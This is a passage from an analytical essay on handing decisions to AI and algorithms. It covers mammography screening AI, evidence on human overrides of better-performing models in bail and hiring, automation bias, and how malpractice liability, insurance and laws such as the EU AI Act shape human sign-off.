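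Two other chief executives on the panel were sympathetic. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said the change would be a "game-changer". David Lubarsky, of the Westchester Medical Center network, called the network's mammography AI "actually better than human beings" and said that for women not at high risk, a negative result was wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

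That number is hard to interpret without a comparable number for radiologists reading the same mammograms. In MASAI's standard group, where two radiologists read the mammograms, there were about 18 interval cancers per 10,000 women. Westchester's software is unlikely to be six times better than two Swedish radiologists, so the figures probably count different things. The Swedish figure covers two years and includes women at high risk and tumours that nobody could have seen at the screening.

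Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's hospitals, said that technology should strengthen doctors' judgement, not replace it. Seth, a radiologist at the software company Rad AI, argued that AI can't yet weigh a finding against a patient's history and symptoms, and that removing the radiologist would leave the hospital and vendor to dispute who was responsible for a mistake. Malpractice insurers have similar worries.

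Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public hospitals, disputed the savings. Radiology staff account for less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, so replacing every radiologist would save at most $92 million a year. That is under 8% of the $1.2 billion deficit the department expects within four years, but still a lot of money for a public hospital system. Brunner also thought the technology wasn't ready, and doubted that lawyers, legislators and lobbyists would "just roll over" and let the rules change. That doubt partly supports Katz, because it treats regulation as an obstacle.

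Some of the critics also have a stake in the outcome. In the podcast that Hall describes, the breast radiologist Wendie Berg worried that autonomous screening could sharply reduce pay, because many practices pay radiologists by the amount they read and much of that pay comes from screening mammograms. Another guest, Amy Patel, chairs the American College of Radiology's advocacy network, but she asked a fair question about whether the evidence was strong enough to justify removing a human reader.

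Katz is probably right about the law. Vara's software can now do in Europe roughly what Katz wants to do with mammograms in New York. Hospitals there would need changes to federal rules as well as the state rules Katz mentioned. But European approval doesn't show that the software is as safe alone as with a radiologist, and MASAI didn't test whether it is. The case for replacing "a great deal of radiologists" is weaker still, because most of them also read other scans, and nobody has shown that software can do the whole job for those.

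## Does a person who can overrule a better machine improve the result?

A radiologist who has to sign a report can also change it, a judge can reject a risk score, and a hiring manager can ignore a test result. When the machine performs better overall, these overrides tend to make the results worse, although a minority of people improve them.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl's broken-leg example is still the best argument for allowing overrides. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, someone who sees him in a hip cast should not trust the formula. Any one such fact is too rare to be worth building into the formula, but there are so many different ones that together they could affect a sizeable share of cases.

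Grove and Meehl replied with an argument that comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no predictions and is right in a fraction *m* of cases. A person overrides a fraction *o* of the predictions, and a fraction *p* of those overrides are right. With only two possible answers, every right override corrects a mistake and every wrong one spoils a correct prediction. Accuracy with overrides is therefore

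*m* + *op* − *o*(1 − *p*) = *m* + *o*(2*p* − 1)

If the machine is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the person overrides 10 of them, 4 correctly and 6 wrongly, accuracy falls to 88%.

Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. This is hard because the person has to pick out cases in which the machine is usually wrong, even though it is wrong in only 10% of cases overall. Someone who overrode 10 cases at random would, on average, correct one mistake and spoil nine correct predictions. If the machine were 99% accurate, there would be only one mistake to find in every hundred cases.

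In the median study comparing formulas with clinicians, the formula was right 73% of the time and the clinicians 68%, according to figures from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quoted on the blog Conversable Economist. If they disagreed on a quarter of the cases, the clinicians would have been right in only 40% of those disagreements.

But experts often disagree with a formula because they weigh the same facts inconsistently, and Grove and Meehl accept that these errors could hide a smaller number of good overrides. They suggest that experts should override only in clear-cut cases. A broken leg in a hip cast is clear-cut because anyone can see the cast and knows it will prevent a trip to the cinema. A parole board that overrides a score because a prisoner seems sincere can't be sure that the prisoner is sincere or how sincerity affects the risk of reoffending. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew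 of no study that had tested whether people's deliberate overrides were any good.

### When one kind of mistake costs more

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but suppose that missing a disease does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. If the software clears a patient and the doctor orders another test anyway, a right override prevents 9 units of harm and a wrong one causes 1. The break-even value of *p* is

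harm from a wrong override / (harm from a wrong override + harm a right override prevents) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%

To dismiss one of the software's warnings, the doctor would have to be right more than 90% of the time.

In the earlier example, if all 10 overrides were orders for another test, the 4 right ones would prevent 36 units of harm and the 6 wrong ones would cause 6. The doctor would prevent 30 units of harm overall while lowering accuracy from 90% to 88%. A hospital might sensibly let one doctor order an extra test but require two to dismiss a warning.

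### Hiring managers and bail judges

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for applicants to a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. After a firm introduced the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer. That mattered to the firms because workers spent their first weeks in paid training and the median worker left after only 99 days.

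The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location choosing from similar applicants. This suggests that managers did not make exceptions mainly because they had noticed something the test missed, since those who made more exceptions should then have hired better workers.

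The data didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. Hoffman and colleagues therefore also looked at applicants whom managers passed over at first and hired in a later month. Of these, greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be chance. At the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions didn't noticeably raise it either.

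These managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Someone choosing an engineer for their own team might do better.

The evidence on bail is stronger. Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city have a narrow legal goal, which is to release most defendants before trial while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases in which 62 judges saw a risk score and a recommendation. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

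Lenient judges usually see more misconduct simply because they release more risky defendants, so the researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Because the court assigned judges more or less at random, they could use the results of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

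The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The remaining 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm.

These six or so judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often and in similar-looking cases. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the algorithm considered, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants, but there was no detectable drop in misconduct.

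Some bail cases do have broken legs, but most judges can't tell which facts are broken legs. One remedy would be to let only the best judges override the algorithm, but even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to identify those judges reliably. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the other judges to focus on the facts that the best judges use.

### Combining people with AI

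*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. The combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. A company can therefore truthfully say that its software makes doctors more accurate, even if the software would be more accurate without them.

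The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's. When people were better, adding the AI made the results 0.46 better than theirs. One set of experiments used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
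| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Across the 106 experiments, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with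 high confidence that a patient didn't have a condition, and fell when its prediction was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by about 4%.

The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own judgment although both came from the same image. If one faint shadow raises both the radiologist's and the AI's estimate of the chance of disease, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate confirmation partly counts the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these two mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

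Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either alone, but the gain could be due to chance. Dividing the work may also help explain the better results of the MASAI trial, where the software chose which mammograms a second radiologist would read.

All of this evidence involves AI much weaker than today's. The pooled experiments were published by June 2023, and the radiologists used an image classifier from 2019. The medical chatbot study described earlier found a similar problem with somewhat later models. A stronger machine makes fewer mistakes for people to correct, so if they override it as often as before, they should do more damage. But current models can discuss a case and answer objections, which might help people use them better.

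### Failing to override

People also accept advice they should reject. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, the person does nothing because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. London police, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

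A person can accept a machine's bad advice, which is automation bias, and still override its good advice too often. Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment in which 292 students predicted other people's scores in a maths test with the help of estimates from either a statistical model or other people. The students were less likely to correct an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and they tended to make smaller changes to the worst estimates. A safeguard against serious errors should do the opposite. Students were, however, 7 percentage points more likely to choose the model over an equally accurate human when they could adjust the estimates. Override rights may therefore help an organisation's staff accept a machine even if they don't make its results more accurate.

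Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and found three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes "solely" by itself, which an agency can get around by having someone approve every output.
- Fourteen stress that officials are free to disagree with the algorithm, although officials who do so usually make the results worse.
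- Seven ask for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

Some of the guidance treats rare disagreement with the machine as a sign that the machine is really deciding. That may be true, but the guidance also encourages people to override more often, whether or not they have a good reason. Green argues that an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

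Human oversight can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but they hadn't chosen to use such a poor system.

Green would instead require agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively, and then to obtain public approval. This is a good answer to the problem of token reviewers. But Green may be too pessimistic about reviewers in general, since the review cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of a child-welfare algorithm's errors.

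### Reasons to keep a person anyway

One reason to let a person overrule a better machine is that people have information the machine lacks, such as a patient's history. But they don't always need the final say to use it. As Grove and Meehl point out, a formula can include a clinician's rating or a nurse's note as an input. The person then observes and records the facts, and the machine combines them. This works for facts that come up often enough for someone to work out their weight. Rare but decisive facts, known as "broken legs", are left to human judgement.

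People can also guard against correlated errors, such as those that automated car lenders may have made in the pandemic. Suppose overrides spoil 2 decisions per 100 in normal conditions but rescue 20 per 100 when the machine has a fault. Overrides are then worthwhile only if the fault affects more than 1 in 11 cases, or if mistakes during a fault do much more harm than usual. They also give no protection if automation bias leads reviewers to repeat the machine's mistake. An organisation may get more protection, at lower cost, by having people check a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answer.

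The person affected may also want to contest a decision. Someone who appeals can point out a fact that the machine lacked or a mistake in the record, so appealed cases probably involve such facts or mistakes more often than cases picked at random. Many people also think they deserve a hearing from someone who can consider their circumstances, whether or not the hearing makes the decision more accurate. But as Green notes, a right of appeal puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, and many won't know about it or have the means to use it.

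### Keeping a person in charge so that they keep trying

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, offer another reason, which concerns effort. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate by giving the boss an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best project with probability *E*, and otherwise suggests nothing. The subordinate can also look for a good project and succeeds with probability *e*, but raising *e* takes more effort.

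The organisation's best project is worth *B* to the organisation, and the employee's favourite is worth a little less, α*B*. If the employee has authority, the employee's favourite goes ahead whenever the employee finds it, and otherwise the AI's suggestion does. The organisation can expect

*e* · α*B* + (1 − *e*) · *E* · *B*

If the AI has authority, its choice comes first and the employee's is the backup:

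*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · α*B*

If the employee made the same effort either way, the organisation would do better with the AI in charge, because it would get *B* instead of α*B* whenever both had found a project. But giving the AI authority reduces the employee's reward for finding one. The employee's favourite project is worth *b* to the employee, and the organisation's best project is worth β*b*, where β is at most 1. An employee with authority who finds nothing must rely on the AI's suggestion, which is worth *E*β*b* on average, where *E* is the chance that the AI finds a project. Finding a project therefore adds (1 − *E*β)*b*. If the AI has authority, the employee's project matters only when the AI has found nothing, so the reward falls to (1 − *E*)*b*. The employee is then more likely to make little effort, or "fall asleep at the wheel", as Athey and colleagues put it.

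In the example below, *B* is $100, α is 0.9, β is 0.5 and *b* is 0.6, and the employee's cost of effort is *e*²/2.

| Chance that the AI finds the best project | Chance that the employee finds a project, if the employee / the AI has authority | Organisation's expected payoff, if the employee / the AI has authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 42% / 24% | $73 / $69 |
| 80% | 36% / 12% | $84 / $82 |
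| 95% | 32% / 3% | $93 / $95 |

When the AI succeeds 80% of the time, more than twice as often as the employee, the organisation still does slightly better with the employee in charge. Once the AI is good enough that *E* is at least α, the organisation does at least as well with the AI in charge. An employee with authority then earns the organisation an average of α*B* and *EB*, which is at most *EB*, while the AI in charge earns at least *EB* even if the employee does nothing.

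The model also implies that if the employee's effort is valuable and falls sharply as the AI improves, the organisation may prefer a worse AI, or even one whose suggestions the employee dislikes, so that the employee keeps making an effort.

This is an argument for keeping people in charge of a machine somewhat better than they are, but it has limits. The basic model's AI either finds the right answer or finds none, while real systems also give wrong answers confidently. The model also assumes that the employee's effort produces useful knowledge, but most of the bail judges' private information made their decisions worse.

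### When is sign-off a formality?

People who sign off on a machine's output have real authority if they have the time and information to form their own view, can disagree without being punished, and can change what happens. Their sign-off is a formality if the output would take effect whatever they thought. Real authority doesn't guarantee good decisions, since the bail judges had it and most of them used it badly.

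The override rate alone is a poor measure of who is deciding. A low rate could mean the reviewer is careless or the machine is excellent. The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

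A better test is whether similar cases end differently when the recommendation changes. The economist Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made judges 30–40% more likely to set lenient bail. Albright argues that this happened because the recommendation partly protected judges from blame if the defendant went on to offend. The judges kept their formal authority but lost some real authority to the algorithm, because its recommendation made one choice safer for them.

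An organisation could run a similar test on purpose. Suppose reviewers approve 80% of applications when the software recommends approval, and 50% of equivalent applications when it recommends refusal. The recommendation changes the outcome in about 30% of cases. A gap near zero would mean that the reviewers decide for themselves, and a gap near 100 points would mean that they almost always follow the software.

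Good advice ought to influence people, so the organisation also needs to know whether they can reject bad advice. It could give reviewers old cases with known answers and attach a wrong software output to some of them. If reviewers spot 80% of the problems alone but only 20% when the output wrongly shows no problem, their sign-off provides much less protection than their unaided accuracy suggests.

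An organisation can measure whether overrides help. When the stakes are low, it could apply a random half of the overrides its staff propose, keep the machine's output for the rest, and compare the results.

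## How do liability and regulation slow delegation, and when do they speed it up?

An organisation may have a good financial reason to keep human reviewers even after finding that their overrides make its results worse, because a reviewer's signature affects who pays for mistakes. A hospital that stops asking doctors to sign off on a machine's decisions may make fewer mistakes but pay a larger share of the cost of each one.

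### Who pays when the software is wrong?

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence usually has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell short of what a competent doctor would have done, and so caused the injury. When software was involved, the court asks whether a competent doctor would have accepted its output. American law holds doctors responsible for malpractice whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026).

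Suing the software company is harder. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software. Courts have hesitated to apply the rules on defective products to software because it isn't a tangible object. Patients also have to identify the flaw in the software's design, since a wrong answer alone doesn't prove there was one. This is hard when even the developers can't fully explain how a model reached its answer.

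In 2015 Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic in Alabama because his father had died of an inherited heart defect. The clinic used a screening program from a company called HeartWise, whose staff entered his measurements into its software. The resulting report classed his heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images. A nurse practitioner told Sampson he was healthy, and 17 days later he died of an inherited heart condition.

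The Alabama Supreme Court rejected the family's negligence claim against HeartWise in 2023. The licence gave the clinic final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, so the company owed no duty of care on those matters, as Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* explains. But the court let a fraud claim continue over how HeartWise had described its program, and revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its two doctors, according to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. The doctors had formal authority over the diagnosis, and the licence helped make them answerable for it, even though the software had done much of the work.

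If a hospital lets software report results without a doctor, the patient has no doctor to sue. The patient would instead sue the hospital, for choosing the software or failing to monitor it, and the vendor, which could no longer argue that a doctor should have caught the mistake. Crootof, Kaminski and Price conclude in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that developers have a reason to keep a person involved as long as the law holds that person liable, even if the person can't affect the outcome.

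### What a signature is worth to a hospital

Suppose a hospital's doctors make harmful errors in 2% of cases, software working alone would make them in 1%, and each error does $100,000 of harm. When a doctor signs the report, the hospital pays 10% of that, and the doctor's insurer and uncompensated patients bear the rest. When the software reports alone, the hospital pays 40%.

| Average per case | Doctor signs | Software reports alone |
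| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to patients | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Hospital's share of the harm | $200 | $400 |
| Cost of the doctor's review | $50 | $0 |
| Hospital's total cost | $250 | $400 |
| Harm plus review, whoever pays | $2,050 | $1,000 |

The hospital saves $150 per case by keeping the doctor, although removing the doctor would save $1,050 overall. The way costs are divided therefore slows delegation. The hospital would save money by removing the doctor only if the software's error rate fell below $250 / $40,000, or 0.625%, which is less than a third of the doctors' rate.

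The result depends on the gap between the two shares. If the hospital paid 40% either way, each case would cost it $850 with the doctor and $400 without. England's public hospitals are closer to that position because they already pay for their employees' negligence. They also owe patients a duty of care that they can't pass to anyone else, so they probably couldn't escape liability by blaming a defective tool, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Many American hospitals rely on radiologists from independent practices with their own insurance, so those hospitals have more to gain from a radiologist's signature.

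In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the association wants vendors to pay instead, along with hospitals that require doctors to use a particular product. That seems fair to a doctor who had no choice about the software, but it could make doctors less valuable to hospitals. In the example, the hospital would do better without the doctor once its share of the liability under sign-off rose above 17.5%.

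A vendor can also take on the risk through an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. If the vendor covered three-quarters of the hospital's bill for autonomous use, the hospital would pay $100 per case instead of $400, and letting the software report alone would become cheaper. But the vendor would expect to pay the other $300 per case, and if it added that to its price, the hospital would again pay $400.

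An indemnity therefore has to lower the total liability as well as shift it to the vendor. It can do so if the vendor is better than the hospital at preventing errors, because paying for errors gives the vendor a direct reason to prevent them. If the vendor cut the error rate to 0.5%, the total liability would be $200 per case, and the hospital and vendor could both gain from removing the doctor.

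Digital Diagnostics, which sells the autonomous eye-screening tool IDx-DR, offers such an indemnity. According to Works in Progress, the company reimburses a clinic for harm from the software's misclassifications if the clinic followed the conditions on the FDA label. A clinic that used it on someone already diagnosed with diabetic eye disease would lose that protection. The company also carries malpractice insurance, as Crootof and colleagues note. It can offer the indemnity partly because the tool looks for one disease and rejects poor images. An indemnity for a program that reads every kind of scan would cover a much wider range of mistakes.

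### Why insurers want a doctor to sign

Works in Progress reports that many malpractice policies now cover only "interpretations reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician", and that the insurer Berkley has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital with such a policy would itself have to pay for mistakes made by unsupervised software.

Insurers worry about correlated error. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 scan readings a year, each reading has a 1% chance of a harmful error, and the insurer pays $40,000 per error. If thousands of doctors make these errors independently, the number of errors each year will almost always be between 900 and 1,100, so the insurer can count on paying about $40 million.

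Now suppose one program does all the readings. It normally gets 0.5% of them wrong, but one year in 20 a faulty update raises the error rate to 10.5%. The long-run average is still 1%. But the insurer pays $20 million in a normal year and $420 million in a bad one, so it needs far more in reserve and has to charge more for the same average risk.

A doctor's signature reduces this danger only if the doctor catches the software's mistakes. Works in Progress describes a 2004 trial in which breast-screening specialists who saw a program's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without the prompts found 68%. The gap was widest when the program missed the cancer, apparently because doctors were reassured by the lack of a prompt. One software fault could therefore cause errors in many signed reports, and the insurer would have to cover them.

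### What jurors think of a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues tested how AI affects jurors' views of a radiologist who makes a mistake. They gave 652 people a case about a missed brain bleed that caused irreversible brain damage, and 682 people a case about a missed lung cancer that killed the patient. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case. Participants saw one of five versions:

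- The radiologist used no AI.
- The AI also missed the problem.
- The AI also missed the problem, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results were wrong.
- The AI flagged the problem.
- The AI flagged the problem, and jurors learned how often its warnings were false.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that jurors who didn't know the AI's error rate sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the problem the radiologist missed than when it had agreed with the radiologist. When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of these jurors sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the error rate. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that missing something the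 AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI.

Radiologists therefore have more reason to act on an AI warning than to dismiss it. If they dismiss a true warning, the patient's lawyer can show it to the jury, but they get no credit for correctly dismissing a false one. They can protect themselves by ordering another scan, which someone else pays for and which may worry a healthy patient. Bernstein's co-author Grayson Baird said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such pressures encourage radiologists not to disagree with AI.

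In a follow-up study, nearly 75% of mock jurors thought the radiologist in the case had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist first read the scan alone and then again with the AI. Reading every scan twice may therefore help protect radiologists from liability, but it would use up much of the time that hospitals hope to save.

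A real jury would also hear expert witnesses and deliberate, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. The direction of the effect still matters because doctors and insurers act on what they expect juries to do. Fear of blame can shift some real authority from radiologists to the software, as it did with the bail judges in Albright's study.

### Who gets the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. The operator thus serves as a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

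One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and drained cooling water from the reactor. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured the reactor's water level, and the reading they used instead was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early news reports mostly blamed the operators.

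Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. They stalled it and failed to recover. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had to take over when the automation could no longer fly the plane and their instruments showed conflicting speeds.

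A court's judgement can be quite different from the first headlines. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over the crash, calling them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, and both planned to appeal. The verdict came 17 years after the crash and cost the companies little, so it may not reassure operators who might be blamed in the meantime.

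Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. The driver had been streaming a television programme and might have stopped the car in time by watching the road, so "little control" doesn't quite describe this case. Still, people are bad at watching a machine for hours when it rarely needs help, and Uber could have planned for that when it gave one person the job.

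### Laws that reserve decisions for people

Some laws require a person to decide even if the organisation is willing to pay for the machine's mistakes. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting software refuse, delay or reduce treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The restriction is aimed at refusals, so software can still help insurers approve requests quickly.

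A signature alone wouldn't protect patients much. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to consider a patient's history. California requires more than a signature, but its requirement will work only if regulators check how the reviewers spend their time.

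Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it suggests. Violators can be fined up to $10,000. It isn't clear that the law is slowing delegation now, because nobody has shown that AI is better than a qualified therapist across the whole job. If someone does show this, the law will slow delegation.

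Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, reject their output and stop them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 14 doesn't restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and it usually doesn't require a person to approve each output. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

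Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act for requiring developers to keep supervisors aware of automation bias without offering guidance on how to do so. The draft also didn't require organisations to give supervisors suitable training and authority, but a separate article of the final Act does. The EU has postponed Article 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

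Other laws reserve decisions for people unintentionally. Only certain professionals may write prescriptions, for example, so software that recommends a drug needs one of them to prescribe it. Regulation can also reward an organisation for keeping a person involved in decisions. Some American medical software avoids FDA review if a clinician can independently check the basis for its advice, and Crootof and colleagues describe how Duke University worked with officials to make sure its sepsis-warning system qualified for this exemption.

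Airliners must have two pilots, although the autopilot flies most of a typical journey. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. In a 2025 study published by EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, researchers concluded that they couldn't show this would be as safe in current cockpits as having two pilots at the controls. The pilot flying might fall asleep or become ill, nobody would check that pilot's actions, and the resting pilot might need several minutes to wake up fully.

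The two-pilot rule is therefore only partly a case of regulation slowing delegation. The autopilot may hold a course better than a person can, but no one has shown that an aircraft with one pilot handles emergencies as well as an aircraft with two. A second pilot doesn't guarantee safety either. Flight 447 crashed even though two pilots were at the controls when the autopilot disconnected, while the captain was resting.

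### When the law favours the machine

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems, which communicate with each other to give the two crews opposite instructions, directed the airliner to climb and the cargo plane to descend. But an air traffic controller, who was working alone and couldn't see those instructions, had told the airliner to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller while the cargo crew followed their system, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

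The international rules hadn't made it clear enough whether pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system or the air traffic controller when the two conflicted. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, then told pilots to follow the system unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Airbus later connected the system to the autopilot on some aircraft, so the plane can carry out the avoidance manoeuvre itself while the pilots watch.

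This is a stronger case for obeying a machine than most. The two systems send the planes in opposite directions, so a crew that overrides its own instruction also undermines the other crew's. The machines also coordinate within seconds, while a controller has to notice the danger and speak to each crew in turn. The new rule threatened few jobs because it applied only to rare emergencies and left controllers in charge of ordinary traffic.

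The law can also speed up delegation by not requiring human involvement. Crootof and colleagues point out that American regulators could have required a person to approve every stock trade, which would have ended high-frequency trading. They also note that human involvement may bring extra legal duties. YouTube reportedly flags copyrighted material automatically partly because a human reviewer would be expected to consider whether the use was legal, which takes longer and costs more.

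In medicine, negligence rules now discourage delegation but could eventually require it, because the standard of care changes as technology improves. In a 1932 American case, a court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A hospital that ignored a reliable cancer detector might one day be held liable for similar reasons.

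English law protects doctors who follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion supports, as long as that opinion withstands logical analysis. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an industry-led group that publishes guidance on how English law applies to new technology. In July 2026, it said a radiologist could face criticism for not using an AI system that was effective at finding tumours, especially without a logical reason to refuse it, according to Clyde & Co. The statement isn't legally binding.

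Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that doctors should have a duty to use or follow AI only if their institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge both the system and its individual outputs. In Berz's view, better average performance isn't enough, because a system that performs well overall may do badly for a minority group, and a doctor who can't see how it reached an answer may be unable to tell whether it suits the patient.

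Requiring institutional endorsement makes sense, because a hospital can test a system on thousands of patients and a single doctor can't. The case for requiring an explanation of each output is weaker. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. An explanation might still help a court decide whether a doctor behaved reasonably, even if it didn't help the doctor make a better decision.

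If courts start to require doctors to defer to a high-performing system, doctors may remain involved but have little left to decide. Crootof and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholar Michael Froomkin and two co-authors that doctors who fear liability may increasingly defer to such a system and lose the skills they would need to question it.

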